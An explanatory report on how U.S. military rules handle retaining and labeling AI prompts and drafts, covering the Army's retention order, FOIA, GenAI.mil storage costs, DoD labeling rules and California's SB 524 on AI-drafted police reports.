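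The difference has grown since Garciga signed the memo. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that by early 2026 the Army and four other branches had adopted GenAI.mil across the force in preference to their older systems. Unless the department adopts a similar rule, the Army's order covers a shrinking share of what soldiers ask language models. It is also unclear whether the order covers the Maven Smart System, the tool most relevant to strikes, because Maven is a program of the Chief Digital and AI Office.

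The order covers commercial software that the Army buys, but compliance was uneven from the start. Garciga told Breaking Defense that he was confident in the Workspace but less sure about the generative features that Palantir, SAP and Salesforce were each adding to their products "a little bit differently". The Army was rewriting its service agreements with vendors to protect its data, and he expected it to miss some things.

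The tools also change quickly. In April 2025 the Army decided to block NIPRGPT, a chatbot from the Air Force Research Laboratory, because of security concerns. It opened the Workspace in May, and GenAI.mil followed in December. Each move leaves old conversations on the previous system. The U.S. Army's *Army Records Management for Decommissioning Systems* (2025) requires the Army to preserve the business information in its own systems according to a retention schedule when it shuts them down. That would protect prompts in a retired Army chatbot, but soldiers' NIPRGPT prompts were on an Air Force system.

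### Whether the National Archives memo changed the order

The Army does not appear to have revised PPM CIO-081 since the National Archives issued its own memo in August 2026. The order stays in effect until the Army replaces or rescinds it, and the chief information officer is supposed to review it by October 1 each year. The staff of Gabriele Chiulli, the acting chief information officer, are rewriting the Army's main information technology regulation, which could eventually absorb or change the order.

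Where the two memos differ, an Army system owner should follow the Army's. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5015.02* (2015) requires its components to maintain records in accordance with National Archives guidance. Under the National Archives memo, each agency mainly decides for itself whether AI material is a record, and must treat material it needs for legal or business reasons as one. The Army can therefore keep more than the Archives requires. It can't use its own memo to keep less, because no agency may destroy a record without an approved schedule.

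The Archives memo could still weaken the Army's order, even if nobody revises the order. An Army system owner must decide which captured elements qualify as official records, and the memo provides a government-wide list of material that probably doesn't qualify. The owner could capture everything, apply the Archives' narrower test, and delete most of it. The owner would have to document the criteria, though, so an inspector could find out what the owner had done and challenge it.

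### Prompts under the Freedom of Information Act

The Army's order requires personnel who use AI prompts and content on official systems for public business to disclose them in response to FOIA requests. The sentence containing this requirement lists no exceptions, but an Army memo can't repeal FOIA's exemptions, so the Army could still withhold classified or deliberative prompts.

More usefully, the order requires system owners to be able to retrieve prompts efficiently when a request arrives. A contract clause between the Department of Homeland Security and OpenAI had referred to the company's own records and storage processes. Enid Zhou, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), questioned whether an agency could access and search such records, according to EPIC's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024). The clause also left unclear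 whether prompts were records. The 2025 order resolves the question of access for systems the Army owns, and it at least implies that some prompts are records.

The Army's FOIA program makes retrieval harder. More than 400 Army offices handle requests, each command or installation manages its own records, and, according to U.S. Army guidance for requesters, no central office holds them all. This works when the records are in a command's own files, but a request for chatbot prompts goes to the command that wrote the document, while the prompts are on a server that somebody else runs. The local FOIA officer would have to find out who drafted the document and then ask the system owner to search that person's history for the right dates. If the drafter used GenAI.mil, the officer would have to ask an office outside the Army.

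Someone then has to read the results. Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, reported that ChatGPT Mil joined GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, and that staff may use it for work involving controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is sensitive material that the government restricts but does not classify. A conversation about a supply contract might combine a harmless question with a company's confidential prices, and a reviewer would have to separate them before releasing the conversation.

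A prompt classified as a record may still be deleted before anyone requests it. King County, Washington, treats prompts and results on county business as public records, open to disclosure, and sets their retention period by content and function. The University of Washington also considers them records, but treats them as brainstorming drafts that staff need to keep only until they have served their purpose. It warns that AI platforms are poor places to keep records, so staff must save elsewhere anything they need to retain. An Army system owner could comply with the order's wording and still choose a retention period closer to the university's.

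### What GenAI.mil produces

GenAI.mil is large enough to test the objection that keeping everything would cost too much. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI in December 2025, when the platform opened, and 1.5 million were using GenAI.mil by June 2026, according to the Pentagon official quoted by DefenseScoop (2026). The most precise count of prompts, from a department post reported in CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), is more than 57 million from 1.3 million users by late May, or about 44 per user over five and a half months. A month later, the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026) put total users above 1.6 million and mentioned "tens of millions of prompts".

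By late September, officials were giving conflicting figures for the platform's use. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that one official told a conference that 1.7 million people had used it, about half a million of them almost every day. The headline of *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure. Both can't be current, because the users in one week can't outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. The lower figure was probably out of date, since Fortune (2026) had reported it three weeks earlier.

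The platform keeps chat histories, so users can return to old conversations. The department doesn't appear to have published how long it keeps them or what happens to them when a user leaves.

### The storage arithmetic

If GenAI.mil has handled 50 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, storing them at 16 kilobytes each would take 0.8 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Sixteen kilobytes holds about 2,500 words of plain text, including the time, the user and the model's name. Attaching 5 megabytes of source documents to every exchange would raise the total to about 250 terabytes.

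The table below extends the calculation, using an assumed price of $300 per terabyte per year. Secure government hosting with backups would cost more, perhaps several times as much. The file sizes are also assumptions.

| What the department keeps | Assumed size | Total | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of 50 million exchanges | 16 KB each | 0.8 TB | $240 |
| Text plus pointers to the sources | 17 KB each | 0.85 TB | $255 |
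| Text plus copies of the sources | About 5 MB each | 250 TB | $75,000 |
| One hour of drone video for 1% of exchanges | 2.25 GB per hour | 1,125 TB | $337,500 |
| 870,000 agent sessions, saving only new text | 100 steps of 16 KB | 1.4 TB | $420 |
| 870,000 agent sessions, saving the full input at each step | 81 MB per session | 70 TB | $21,000 |

The 250-terabyte figure is probably too high for attached documents. Users had uploaded 6.9 million documents by the spring, which at 5 megabytes each come to about 35 terabytes if the system stores each file once. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes ChatGPT Mil as a service for "document-heavy unclassified work", organized around chats, files and projects. Staff on the same project will often ask many questions about one file, and the log has to keep only one copy of it.

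Video takes up far more space than text. An hour of footage at a modest 5 megabits per second takes up 2.25 gigabytes, as much as the text of 140,000 exchanges. If one exchange in a hundred drew on an hour of drone video, the video would take up more than four times as much space as the sources for all 50 million exchanges. Satellite images would have a similar effect. Storage will matter more as the department expands to the secret and top-secret networks, where officials plan to bring the latest models and analysts are more likely to work with footage. Recording a pointer to the file and the relevant minutes would avoid the need to copy the footage, as long as the video archive keeps it.

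Agents raise a different problem because they work in many steps, and the model generally has to receive the earlier steps again to take the next one. If an agent adds 16 kilobytes at each of 100 steps, and the log saves everything the model received each time, one session fills about 81 megabytes. Saving only the new text at each step takes 1.6 megabytes, and an engineer could rebuild the full input from it as long as the software never shortened or rewrote the earlier steps. Long-running agents often do this, so a compact log would also have to record each change.

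The number of staff also does not limit how many agents run. Harper cites an official spring count of 100,000 agents, and CDAO's June figure was in the hundreds of thousands. If 100,000 agents each ran once an hour for a year, the compact logs alone would take about 1,400 terabytes, more than all the other text and sources in the table.

Ordinary chat will grow too, but more manageably. If half a million daily users each sent 20 prompts on 250 working days, they would produce 2.5 billion exchanges a year. The text would fill 40 terabytes and cost $12,000 a year to store. Copying 5 megabytes of sources for each exchange would raise that to about 12,500 terabytes and $3.75 million a year. At that scale, whether to copy sources or point to them is worth debating, but the cost of keeping the text is still trivial.

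### Search, review and legal holds

Running a records system involves many tasks besides providing disk space, and most of them need people. The Department of Defense's *Information Technology Planning for Electronic Records Management* (2023), a manual for the people who build and buy the department's software, has separate sections on retention planning, metadata, capture, storage, search, disposal, maintenance, access control and reporting.

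If a single FOIA request or investigation turns up 10,000 exchanges, and a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends two minutes on each, the review takes 333 hours and costs $20,000. On the same assumptions as the table, that would pay for storing the text of all 50 million exchanges for more than 80 years. These rates are invented, but the reviewer would have to work about 80 times faster for the review to cost as little as one year of that storage.

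Sorting takes a lot of time for the same reason. If users had to label each exchange as a record or a non-record, and each label took five seconds, labeling 50 million exchanges would take about 69,000 hours, or 35 years of full-time work. Many of the labels would also be wrong, since people in a hurry tend to click whatever lets them move on.

A legal hold is an order to stop deleting material that may matter to a lawsuit or inquiry, and it adds to the burden. If the system can pick out one headquarters' conversations about one warehouse, the hold affects a few hundred exchanges. If it can't, the department has to suspend deletion for a whole unit or for everyone, and someone has to remember to lift the hold years later.

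Lawyers who advise private companies share the Australian archivists' worry about keeping too much. Advice published by the National Law Review recommends sorting prompts by content and business purpose, and generally disposing of exploratory ones that don't inform a decision. That is sensible for a company's marketing plans, but prompts about a strike are much harder to sort, because one that looked exploratory when it was written may turn out months later to be the only sign that somebody had doubts about a building.

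Language models could do much of this work, searching logs, grouping related conversations and suggesting which ones are records, for far less than $60 an hour. An official would still have to be accountable for what the department released or destroyed. But the department is short of computing power. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said at the September conference that the spread of AI into everything scared him, mainly because of capacity, according to Harper. Using a model to reread and classify every exchange would take up computing power that is also needed to answer people's prompts.

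Setting retention by tool or by job would be cheaper than sorting each prompt, and it would spare the analyst and the program office most of that work. The 2023 manual already lists position-based retention as something for system builders to consider. Under that approach, a person's post determines how long the department keeps their material. The department could keep everything from its targeting tools for as long as it keeps the target file, and delete general office chats after a fixed period unless a hold applied. A strike paragraph that an analyst wrote in the office chatbot would then be deleted with the other chats, so the fixed period would have to be long enough for complaints to arrive. The records would need only modest storage. If one exchange in a thousand concerned a strike, those 50,000 exchanges and their sources would fill 250 gigabytes, about as much as a laptop holds.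 With an hour of video attached to each, they would fill about 113 terabytes and cost $34,000 a year to store, before the extra expense of a classified network.

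## Defense Department rules on labeling AI-generated content

A stored prompt only helps an investigator who knows to ask for it. The signed warehouse memo doesn't show that software drafted the paragraph about civilians, so without a label she might never request the log. The Defense Department has detailed rules on labeling AI-generated content, but they apply to press releases, photographs and other public affairs material. Only brief guidance, some of it unpublished, covers the documents that staffs write for one another.

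### When the public affairs instruction requires a notice

DoD Instruction 5400.19, *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence*, took effect on July 28, 2025. It binds the military services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands when they use AI to communicate with the press, the public or their own personnel.

A Defense Department instruction requires public affairs staff to give notice when generative AI created content that is central to the final product. If the AI only edited the text, for example to make it read more smoothly, the instruction recommends a notice but doesn't usually require one. It does require one if the text carries a byline, or if readers would otherwise be likely to misunderstand the information or be concerned about it.

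A decision matrix lays this out as a grid. The columns separate central content from editing, and the rows separate material on national security, sensitive operations or public safety from templated and non-templated routine communication. All three rows have the same entries, so an AI-drafted release about an airstrike needs a notice under the same conditions as a templated announcement about a parade. A command may write its own stricter matrix, but not a looser one.

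The notice must state the purpose or extent of the AI use and that relevant personnel reviewed the information and verified it as appropriate for release. The instruction's sample notice mentions "elements of AI-generated content" that personnel "reviewed and edited". A reader can't tell whether the software wrote one sentence or nearly all of them, so the sample barely meets the instruction's requirement.

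"Appropriate for release" is also a weaker assurance than "accurate". The instruction suggests some checks on accuracy, such as confirming that newer sources haven't shown the information to be wrong or outdated. Anyone who made that check on the warehouse paragraph would have had to look up the survey's date. But these checks are optional examples, and the notice doesn't have to list the ones the reviewer made.

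### Metadata, content credentials and questions from readers

Staff must also record the extent of AI use and the human review in the description field of the file's metadata. The department's chief information officer, working with the Chief Digital and AI Office, can require more and is supposed to define metadata for AI-generated content to support records management. The instruction itself doesn't require staff to record the prompt or the model's name.

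The instruction imposes one duty that is hard to meet without a record. If a notice doesn't identify the specific elements that AI created, public affairs staff must be able to identify them on request. Few people could do that from memory six months later, so an office would need to keep the model's output and compare it with the published text. The instruction doesn't require anyone to keep outputs, nor does it specify who may ask or how long the duty lasts.

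The rules address prompts mainly as a security matter. Staff who notice new, repetitive and unexpected outputs must report them with the prompts that produced them, because such outputs can mean that someone has compromised the model. Staff don't have to report prompts that produce ordinary text.

The rules for images are stricter. Staff must disclose any use of generative AI to create or edit an image, and must label the photorealistic images they make this way as photo illustrations. Viewers must be able to recognize such an image as an illustration even without the label. Where possible, the department's public affairs imagery should also carry durable content credentials, whether or not AI was involved. These are metadata, cryptographically sealed to a file, that can show where it came from, how people edited it and which tools they used.

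Content credentials are the closest thing in the instruction to an edit history. They work better for photographs, which people usually share as single files, than for text, which people copy from a chat window into a memo and then into a briefing. The credentials aren't copied with the text. Valid credentials also show only that nobody has tampered with the file's recorded history, not that the content is true.

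The instruction warns that the public may find AI-generated visuals less credible even when staff label them properly. An office worried about its credibility therefore has a reason to avoid them, but also a reason to leave off the label when it thinks nobody will notice.

None of these rules applies to the warehouse memo, because the instruction expressly excludes uses of AI outside public affairs. An AI-drafted press release announcing the strike would need a notice, but the memo the commander relied on would not.

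Reports to Congress probably fall outside the instruction as well, since they aren't usually public affairs products. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil for these reports with the encouragement of Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer. Congressional staff may therefore be reading AI-drafted reports without being told.

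### Guidance for everything else

The department issued its broadest guidance on labels in October 2023 and kept the text internal. A spokesperson summarized it for DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI*, saying that "appropriate labeling is encouraged" for documents that people create with the help of generative AI. Under the guidance, personnel remained accountable for their decisions and were supposed to cross-check all outputs, and the services could write stricter rules.

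A second department-wide memo, on "guidelines and guardrails", followed in July 2024. Only authorized personnel can get it, by written request, so outsiders can't tell whether it turned the encouragement into a requirement. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the public toolkit that puts the memo into practice is for leaders of AI projects. It offers 33 additional tools for dealing with the risks of generative AI, but it isn't mainly meant for officers who only want to know how to mark a memo.

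The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), which Leonel Garciga signed that June, provides that users "should label any document" they create wholly or partly with AI output. Users decide whether to add a citation based on how much transparency matters in each case. They should also "distrust and verify" every output before using it. The guidance doesn't specify where a label goes, what it contains, or whether it names the tool. It also doesn't require anyone to keep the prompt, which Garciga didn't order until 2025.

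The Marine Corps borrowed most of this text six months later but strengthened the wording on labeling. *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (NAVMC 5239.1, 2024) makes users "responsible for labeling" such documents. It applies to the whole force, not just public affairs, so a Marine who used a model to draft the warehouse memo would have to label it. That makes it the firmest of the published rules for operational documents. Still, it leaves citation to the user's judgment, prescribes no wording for the label, and doesn't mention keeping prompts.

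Later Marine Corps messages added little about labeling. One from February 2025 only announced the guidance. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), issued in January, made GenAI.mil the service's standard platform. It requires Marines to verify outputs before official use and makes them accountable for the results, but it doesn't mention labels. It cites the earlier guidance as the basis for verification, so the labeling requirement presumably still applies.

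The January message also cites two documents from 2023: the department's October interim guidance and a September Navy memo that the Marine Corps' own 2024 guidance had listed as superseded. The Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a reference page for Marines that includes an update from late November 2026, still lists both. The page also advises Marines to keep documentation of AI-assisted official products "for accountability", but doesn't specify whether that means prompts, drafts or just a note. It isn't clear that the portal has authority to require any of this.

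The department doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the 2023 guidance. *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs* (Peck, 2026) describes the newest AI guidance that bears on labels, a National Guard Bureau memo of July 20, 2026, which is again for public affairs. The Department of the Air Force's web page of data and AI policies doesn't include a public labeling rule, though many of its documents open only with a military identity card. One of them, a guide to writing prompts, is meant for non-combat work and not for real-time operational decisions.

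Students face clearer rules than staff officers do. Under Marine Corps University's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), students must cite any AI output they borrow directly and disclose other uses of the tools. Failing to do so counts as plagiarism, and they could face a disciplinary board. The policy's paragraph on staff directs them to verify AI content and never treat it as the "sole source" for an administrative decision, but it doesn't mention labels. An undisclosed AI-generated paragraph in a staff memo would violate one sentence of the 2024 guidance.

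Programmers also have a stricter duty. In September 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, issued a software instruction that requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, so that others can assess the risks and trace AI-driven components. None of the published guidance on memos requires a targeting staff to record which model generated a sentence about civilians.

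### Marking intelligence that no person has touched

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, uses a label for a different purpose. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference in June 2025 that the agency now puts a standard template around every AI-generated product, labeling it "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Freedberg (2025) reported in Breaking Defense that Whitworth said "no human hands" take part in making or sending out these products and suggested that no other American intelligence agency routinely used such a label. Whitworth said the label was needed because combat commanders, the defense secretary and the president need to know what they are looking at.

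The NGA uses this marking to warn commanders that nobody has checked a product, while public affairs offices use their notice to assure readers that somebody has. If a military document is marked only "AI-generated," readers can't tell whether anyone has checked it.

Most staff writing falls between what the NGA's marking and the public affairs notice describe. An analyst wrote the prompt for the warehouse memo, a lawyer changed a sentence, and a commander signed it, so the NGA's marking would be false. But the lawyer's edit doesn't show that anyone compared the paragraph with the three reports, so the public affairs notice would imply more checking than anyone could prove from the file.

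The NGA's marking could also get lost. If one of the reports behind the memo had been a machine-generated image analysis, a language model summarizing it could have dropped the marking as easily as it dropped the survey's age. The commander would then have read a conclusion that no person had checked as if it were ordinary intelligence. Public affairs staff who repost material must carry over any AI notice in the original, but the published service guidance has no equivalent rule for a summary or a target folder.

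### The Air University proposal

In December 2024, Air University, the Air Force's center for military education, published a more demanding proposal, *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing* (DeLaCerda, 2024). Under the proposal, anyone who used generative AI to write an official Air Force document would have to disclose the use prominently, certify that a human had verified the generated text, and cite each generated passage. DeLaCerda, a major and Air Force lawyer, suggested adding the rule to the service's manuals on official correspondence.

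His sample statement certifies that "a human" checked the text, without specifying that it was the author. In military offices, one officer commonly researches and drafts a document that another signs, and under this wording either of them or another staff member could do the checking. The citations would follow *The Chicago Manual of Style*, which recommends giving enough detail for readers to understand which tool the writer used and what it generated.

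DeLaCerda's first reason is reliability. He cites Stanford studies from 2024 in which four popular models invented answers to more than half of the legal questions, and two specialized legal tools did so in 17% to 33% of cases. Those models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current error rates. His second reason, traceability, is less dated. A generated sentence may come without a source that readers can look up, as they can with an ordinary footnote. GenAI.mil can now base its answers on documents that users provide, which helps writers trace claims but helps readers only if the finished document cites those sources.

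He also argues that if nobody discloses AI use, every reader has to inspect every document for invented facts, which would take more time than a unit has. Some American judges already require lawyers to certify that they have checked AI-drafted filings, and California requires a disclosure on police reports that officers write with AI.

His scheme exempts spelling checkers, search engines and other tools that only lead the writer to a separate source or prompt an independent human decision. This exemption is harder to apply to a model that condenses intelligence reports. The analyst could say that the model only pointed her to the reports, which she then read herself. If she retyped the model's paragraph in slightly different words, she might sincerely believe she had nothing to disclose.

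The absence of a label is a bigger problem, because an unlabeled memo today could mean either that nobody used AI or that somebody forgot to disclose it. DeLaCerda considered requiring a statement on every document, including those written without AI, but rejected the idea as excessive. He pointed out that authors don't certify that each memo is free of plagiarism, because readers expect integrity. That comparison made more sense in 2024, since the services forbid plagiarism but now encourage AI use. In a footnote, DeLaCerda accepted that there would be a better case for statements on all documents if unattributed use became normal.

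If nearly every memo carried a disclosure, readers would soon stop noticing it. A citation attached to a specific passage would remain more useful, since it shows readers which sentences to check. Adding citations is more work, though, and a targeting staff under time pressure would probably resent it. DeLaCerda suggests that commanders could waive the requirements, but only at a high level because waivers could damage trust. But commanders would be most tempted to use waivers for urgent strikes, when staff have the least time to check the text.

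### What a label would add to the warehouse memo

Suppose the analyst had labeled her memo. How much the investigator learned would depend on the kind of label:

| Label | What the investigator learns | What she still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "Created in part with AI" | Software drafted some of the text, so a log may exist | Which part, which tool, and what the analyst asked for |
| The public affairs sample notice | The same, and that staff reviewed and edited the text | Who reviewed it and whether they saw the survey |
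| DeLaCerda's disclosure, certification and citation | The tool, the generated passage, and any source that the analyst cited to support it | The exact prompt, the earlier draft and the lawyer's change |

The shortest label would satisfy the Army and Marine guidance, since neither requires particular wording. It would still be useful because the investigator would know to ask for the log before somebody deleted it. But it wouldn't identify the model, even while the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

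The public affairs notice might do some harm here. It would be true, since a lawyer did review and edit the paragraph, but a commander who read the notice before signing could reasonably think someone had checked the claim about civilians against the reports.

DeLaCerda's scheme is the most likely to reveal the survey's age before the strike. He thinks authors should leave out generated text that they can't support with an outside source. To support the sentence about civilians, the analyst would have had to find the survey, and she would probably have noticed that it was two years old. But certifying a text's accuracy catches invented facts better than missing ones, and she might still not have told the commander the survey's age. "Available reporting indicates no civilian presence" accurately describes the three reports, so she could honestly have certified it without adding the date.

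The people who wrote the memo also wrote all of these labels, so if the investigator doubts one, she needs a record to check it against. Even a staff that labels every document correctly may have deleted all the prompts.

### Connecting the label to a stored log

An investigator could also use a label to find the exchange. The tool would number each exchange and store the prompt, output, list of retrieved sources, model identifier and time under that number. When the analyst exported the paragraph, the tool would add a line to the memo, such as "Paragraph 3 drafted with AI, exchange 40718", and write the same number into the file's metadata. The line would remain if somebody printed the memo or pasted its full text elsewhere. A clerk could use the metadata to search the target folders by exchange number.

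The tool could also write a hash of the model's output into the metadata. A hash is a short code calculated from the output, and changing even one character would change the code. The investigator could recalculate the hash from the stored output and compare it with the one in the metadata. If they matched and the memo's metadata was intact, she would know that nobody had altered the output since the export.

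This arrangement would partly fill a gap in the Army's retention order, which doesn't clearly protect edits that people make after they paste text into a word processor. By comparing the model's last output with the signed memo, the investigator could see that someone had softened the sentence about civilians. She would still need the marked-up copy or the word processor's history to show that the lawyer made the change.

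The department already recommends most of the logging to its software teams. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* recommends versioning and auditing prompts, and logging prompts, outputs and the actions of AI agents. A targeting tool would need the same kind of log, plus an export function that puts the number in the document.

An analyst can bypass the export function by copying a paragraph into a blank memo, because the number isn't copied with the text. A command could disable copying, which staff would hate, or have the tool add the number to copied text, which staff could delete. Someone could also check memos against the log for matching text, but that would catch only passages that staff had barely changed.

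The number is also useless once the log is gone. If the office chatbot deletes its history after 90 days and the command keeps the target folder for decades, most of the folder's labels will eventually refer to deleted logs. Citing an exchange in an official memo might help to show that the log is worth preserving under the National Archives' August 2026 memo, because the command would be relying on it to document a decision. A safer option would be for the tool to copy the text of the exchange, which takes up little space, into the target folder when the commander signs. The investigator could then use the number to find the rest of the session.

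## California's law on AI-drafted police reports

California requires a police agency that uses AI to write an official report to keep the model's first draft for as long as it keeps the signed report. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 524 (SB 524), on October 10, 2025, according to KVPR (2025), a public radio station in Fresno. The law doesn't apply to military staff, but it puts into practice the idea of storing an AI draft with the text that a person signed.

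### What the law requires

*California SB 524*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, reproduces the law's text, which requires each agency to have a policy on AI-drafted reports. Each such report must name every AI program the officer used and state prominently, on each page or in the body, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true.

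The law defines a first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The agency must also keep an audit trail for as long as it keeps the report. At a minimum, the trail must identify the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report.

An investigator in the warehouse case would want more than California's law requires. The agency doesn't have to keep the officer's prompt or any version between the first draft and the signed report. It must name the program, but it could probably give just the product's name without identifying the underlying model.

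The audit trail doesn't have to show who edited the text, either. An earlier version of the bill, printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), a July legislative analysis, would have required it to identify anyone who changed a report. The Assembly later narrowed the audit trail requirement, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025), which analyzed the final bill.

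The law covers only tools that draft a narrative from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report. An officer who typed notes into an ordinary chatbot would arguably not be covered. A military rule with the same wording would not cover the analyst in the warehouse case, because she typed her request.

The law's provision that a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement would be worth copying. If the model wrote that a driver agreed to a search and the officer corrected it, a lawyer would have trouble using the two texts to argue that the officer had changed his story. Staff officers might object less to a rule requiring their drafts to be kept if it gave them the same protection.

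The Peace Officers Research Association of California opposed the bill in July. It argued that the disclosure would stigmatize officers' work and give defense lawyers a way to challenge it, and that keeping drafts and logs would cost money and take officers away from other duties. By the final vote in September, the list of opponents named two sheriffs' offices but no longer included this group or the police chiefs' association. The narrower audit trail may be one reason the two associations were no longer listed.

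### Draft One and the missing drafts

The best-known of these tools is Draft One, from the body camera company Axon. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps. The camera's audio uploads when the officer stops recording, and software transcribes it. About five minutes later, the officer can choose a recording, enter the type of incident and the severity of the charge, and pick a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software suggests details to add, and the officer types or speaks them. The model then writes a draft, with bracketed gaps for details missing from the audio. The officer edits it, signs an acknowledgment, and either submits the report in Axon's own records system or copies the text into another company's.

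In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used public records requests and Axon's manuals to find out what records Draft One kept. It found that Draft One did not save the first draft or any later version, and that the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgment, but not which words were the officer's and which were the AI's.

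Axon had openly told its customers that it didn't store the original draft. One of its product managers said at a roundtable that this was "by design", because the last thing the company wanted was to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and attorneys' offices. The user guide gives a more ordinary reason for part of the design, which is to avoid storing reports outside an agency's own records system.

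Axon replied in a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* that Draft One mirrors the way police have long written reports, where only the final, approved version is saved and discoverable. An Axon executive also said that officers aren't required to save every draft they type in a word processor.

EFF has the stronger argument. An officer who revises his own draft is its only author, so he is responsible for every word in every version. With Draft One, a phrase like "made a threatening gesture" could be the officer's observation or the model's inference from the audio, and the signed report doesn't show which.

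Police agencies gave EFF very different answers when it asked for their AI-drafted reports. The department in Lafayette, Indiana, replied that it had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one". Police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find the AI-drafted reports that a Politico reporter had requested in 2024 until Axon, which was tracking them internally, exported the data. A label can therefore help someone find all of an agency's AI-drafted reports, even if it seems too vague to help the reader of a single report.

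Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) describes a program in which a language model compared participating agencies' drafts with the submitted reports and summarized the officers' edits. Axon could keep the summaries for up to seven years. The software removed names and other personal details, so the summaries would be little use to a lawyer asking about a particular arrest, but they show that the comparison wasn't technically difficult.

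### Compliance and cost

While the bill was pending, its supporters disagreed about whether Draft One could comply. The California Public Defenders Association, its sponsor, told legislators that an agency would only have to adjust the program's settings. EFF argued that the product couldn't comply, and at the time it was right about the requirement to save drafts. After Newsom signed the bill, EFF wrote that departments would have to get Axon to change the product, have officers save the drafts themselves, or stop using it.

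Axon changed the product to save the original draft, but not the officer's edited versions. Its guide gives December 2025 as the release date for this feature. The May 2026 revision of the guide still describes the release in the future tense, though it also lists the stored drafts among the reports that administrators can run.

Draft storage is off by default so that an agency doesn't start storing drafts before it has updated its policies. An agency can also set drafts to be deleted along with the underlying recording. If the agency keeps reports longer than recordings, this setting would delete drafts earlier than SB 524 allows, so the agency could break the law even with a tool that is able to comply. Axon warns such agencies not to use the setting.

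The cost of complying looks small. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated in *SB 524* (2025) that the state's roughly 600 agencies might together spend more than $150,000 on new policies and on making sure their tools complied. A total of $150,000 would be about $250 per agency. The committee made this estimate before the law took effect and didn't itemize storage, but text takes up very little space.

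Agencies have moved at different speeds. In *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department (LASD) listed the new duties for its staff and told them to expect a formal policy later. San Diego's police barred officers from using AI for reports earlier in 2026, then on July 31 asked companies for information about a tool that would help write them. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026) reported that the department valued a contract for the tool at between $500,000 and $3 million. Keeping the tool's drafts would cost very little by comparison.

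These are signs that agencies are preparing, but they don't show whether any agency has kept its drafts properly or whether a draft has changed the outcome of a case. Some prosecutors had avoided these questions. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, for example, told police that it wouldn't accept narratives produced with AI.

It is also unclear how much time the tools save. The only randomized trial that the Assembly's privacy committee knew of found that the tools made no measurable difference to the time officers spent writing reports. The trial was published in 2024, so newer tools may do better.

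### Comparing the draft with the signed text

A driver might keep saying "yeah" while an officer explains that he wants to look inside the car. EFF raised this kind of case because a model working from audio might mistake a "yeah" that meant "I'm listening" for consent. The table shows an invented two-sentence draft and what two officers might do with it.

| Version | Text | Difference from the draft |
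|---|---|---|
| Model's draft | The driver said he had two beers. He agreed to a search of the car. | |
| Officer A | The driver said he had two beers. He never agreed to a search of the car. | One word added |
| Officer B | The driver stated that he had consumed two beers. He consented to a vehicle search. | Five words removed, five added |

Comparison software finds the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order, then marks everything else as removed or added. Officer A's version differs by one word, but that word reverses a claim that the legality of the search might depend on. Officer B replaced five of the draft's 15 words without changing anything that matters.

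The comparison shows a lawyer that the model's first draft included a statement that the driver had agreed, which Officer A rejected and Officer B kept. To learn which officer was right, she has to listen to the recording. The audit trail identifies the recording, but SB 524 doesn't itself require the agency to keep it.

She couldn't reliably reconstruct any of this from the signed report alone. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarizes an experiment in which health workers read replies to patients and judged whether a doctor or a model had written them. They recognized the model's replies 73% of the time and the doctors' replies 50% of the time. The model was GPT-3.5, and replies from current models are probably harder to recognize.

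In the warehouse case, an investigator with the first draft would have seen that the survey's age was later removed from the memo, but she would probably have blamed a person. The software left it out of the second, shorter draft, which California's rule doesn't cover.

Draft One's "Shorter" and "Longer" buttons raise the same difficulty, because an officer can press them before inserting the draft into the report. Axon's guide describes the saved draft as the initial version that the officer reviews before inserting it, which doesn't make clear whether the original or the revised draft is saved if the officer first asks for a shorter one. The statute's definition points to the original. Saving both would be safer and would take a few more kilobytes of storage.

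### Edits as evidence of human review

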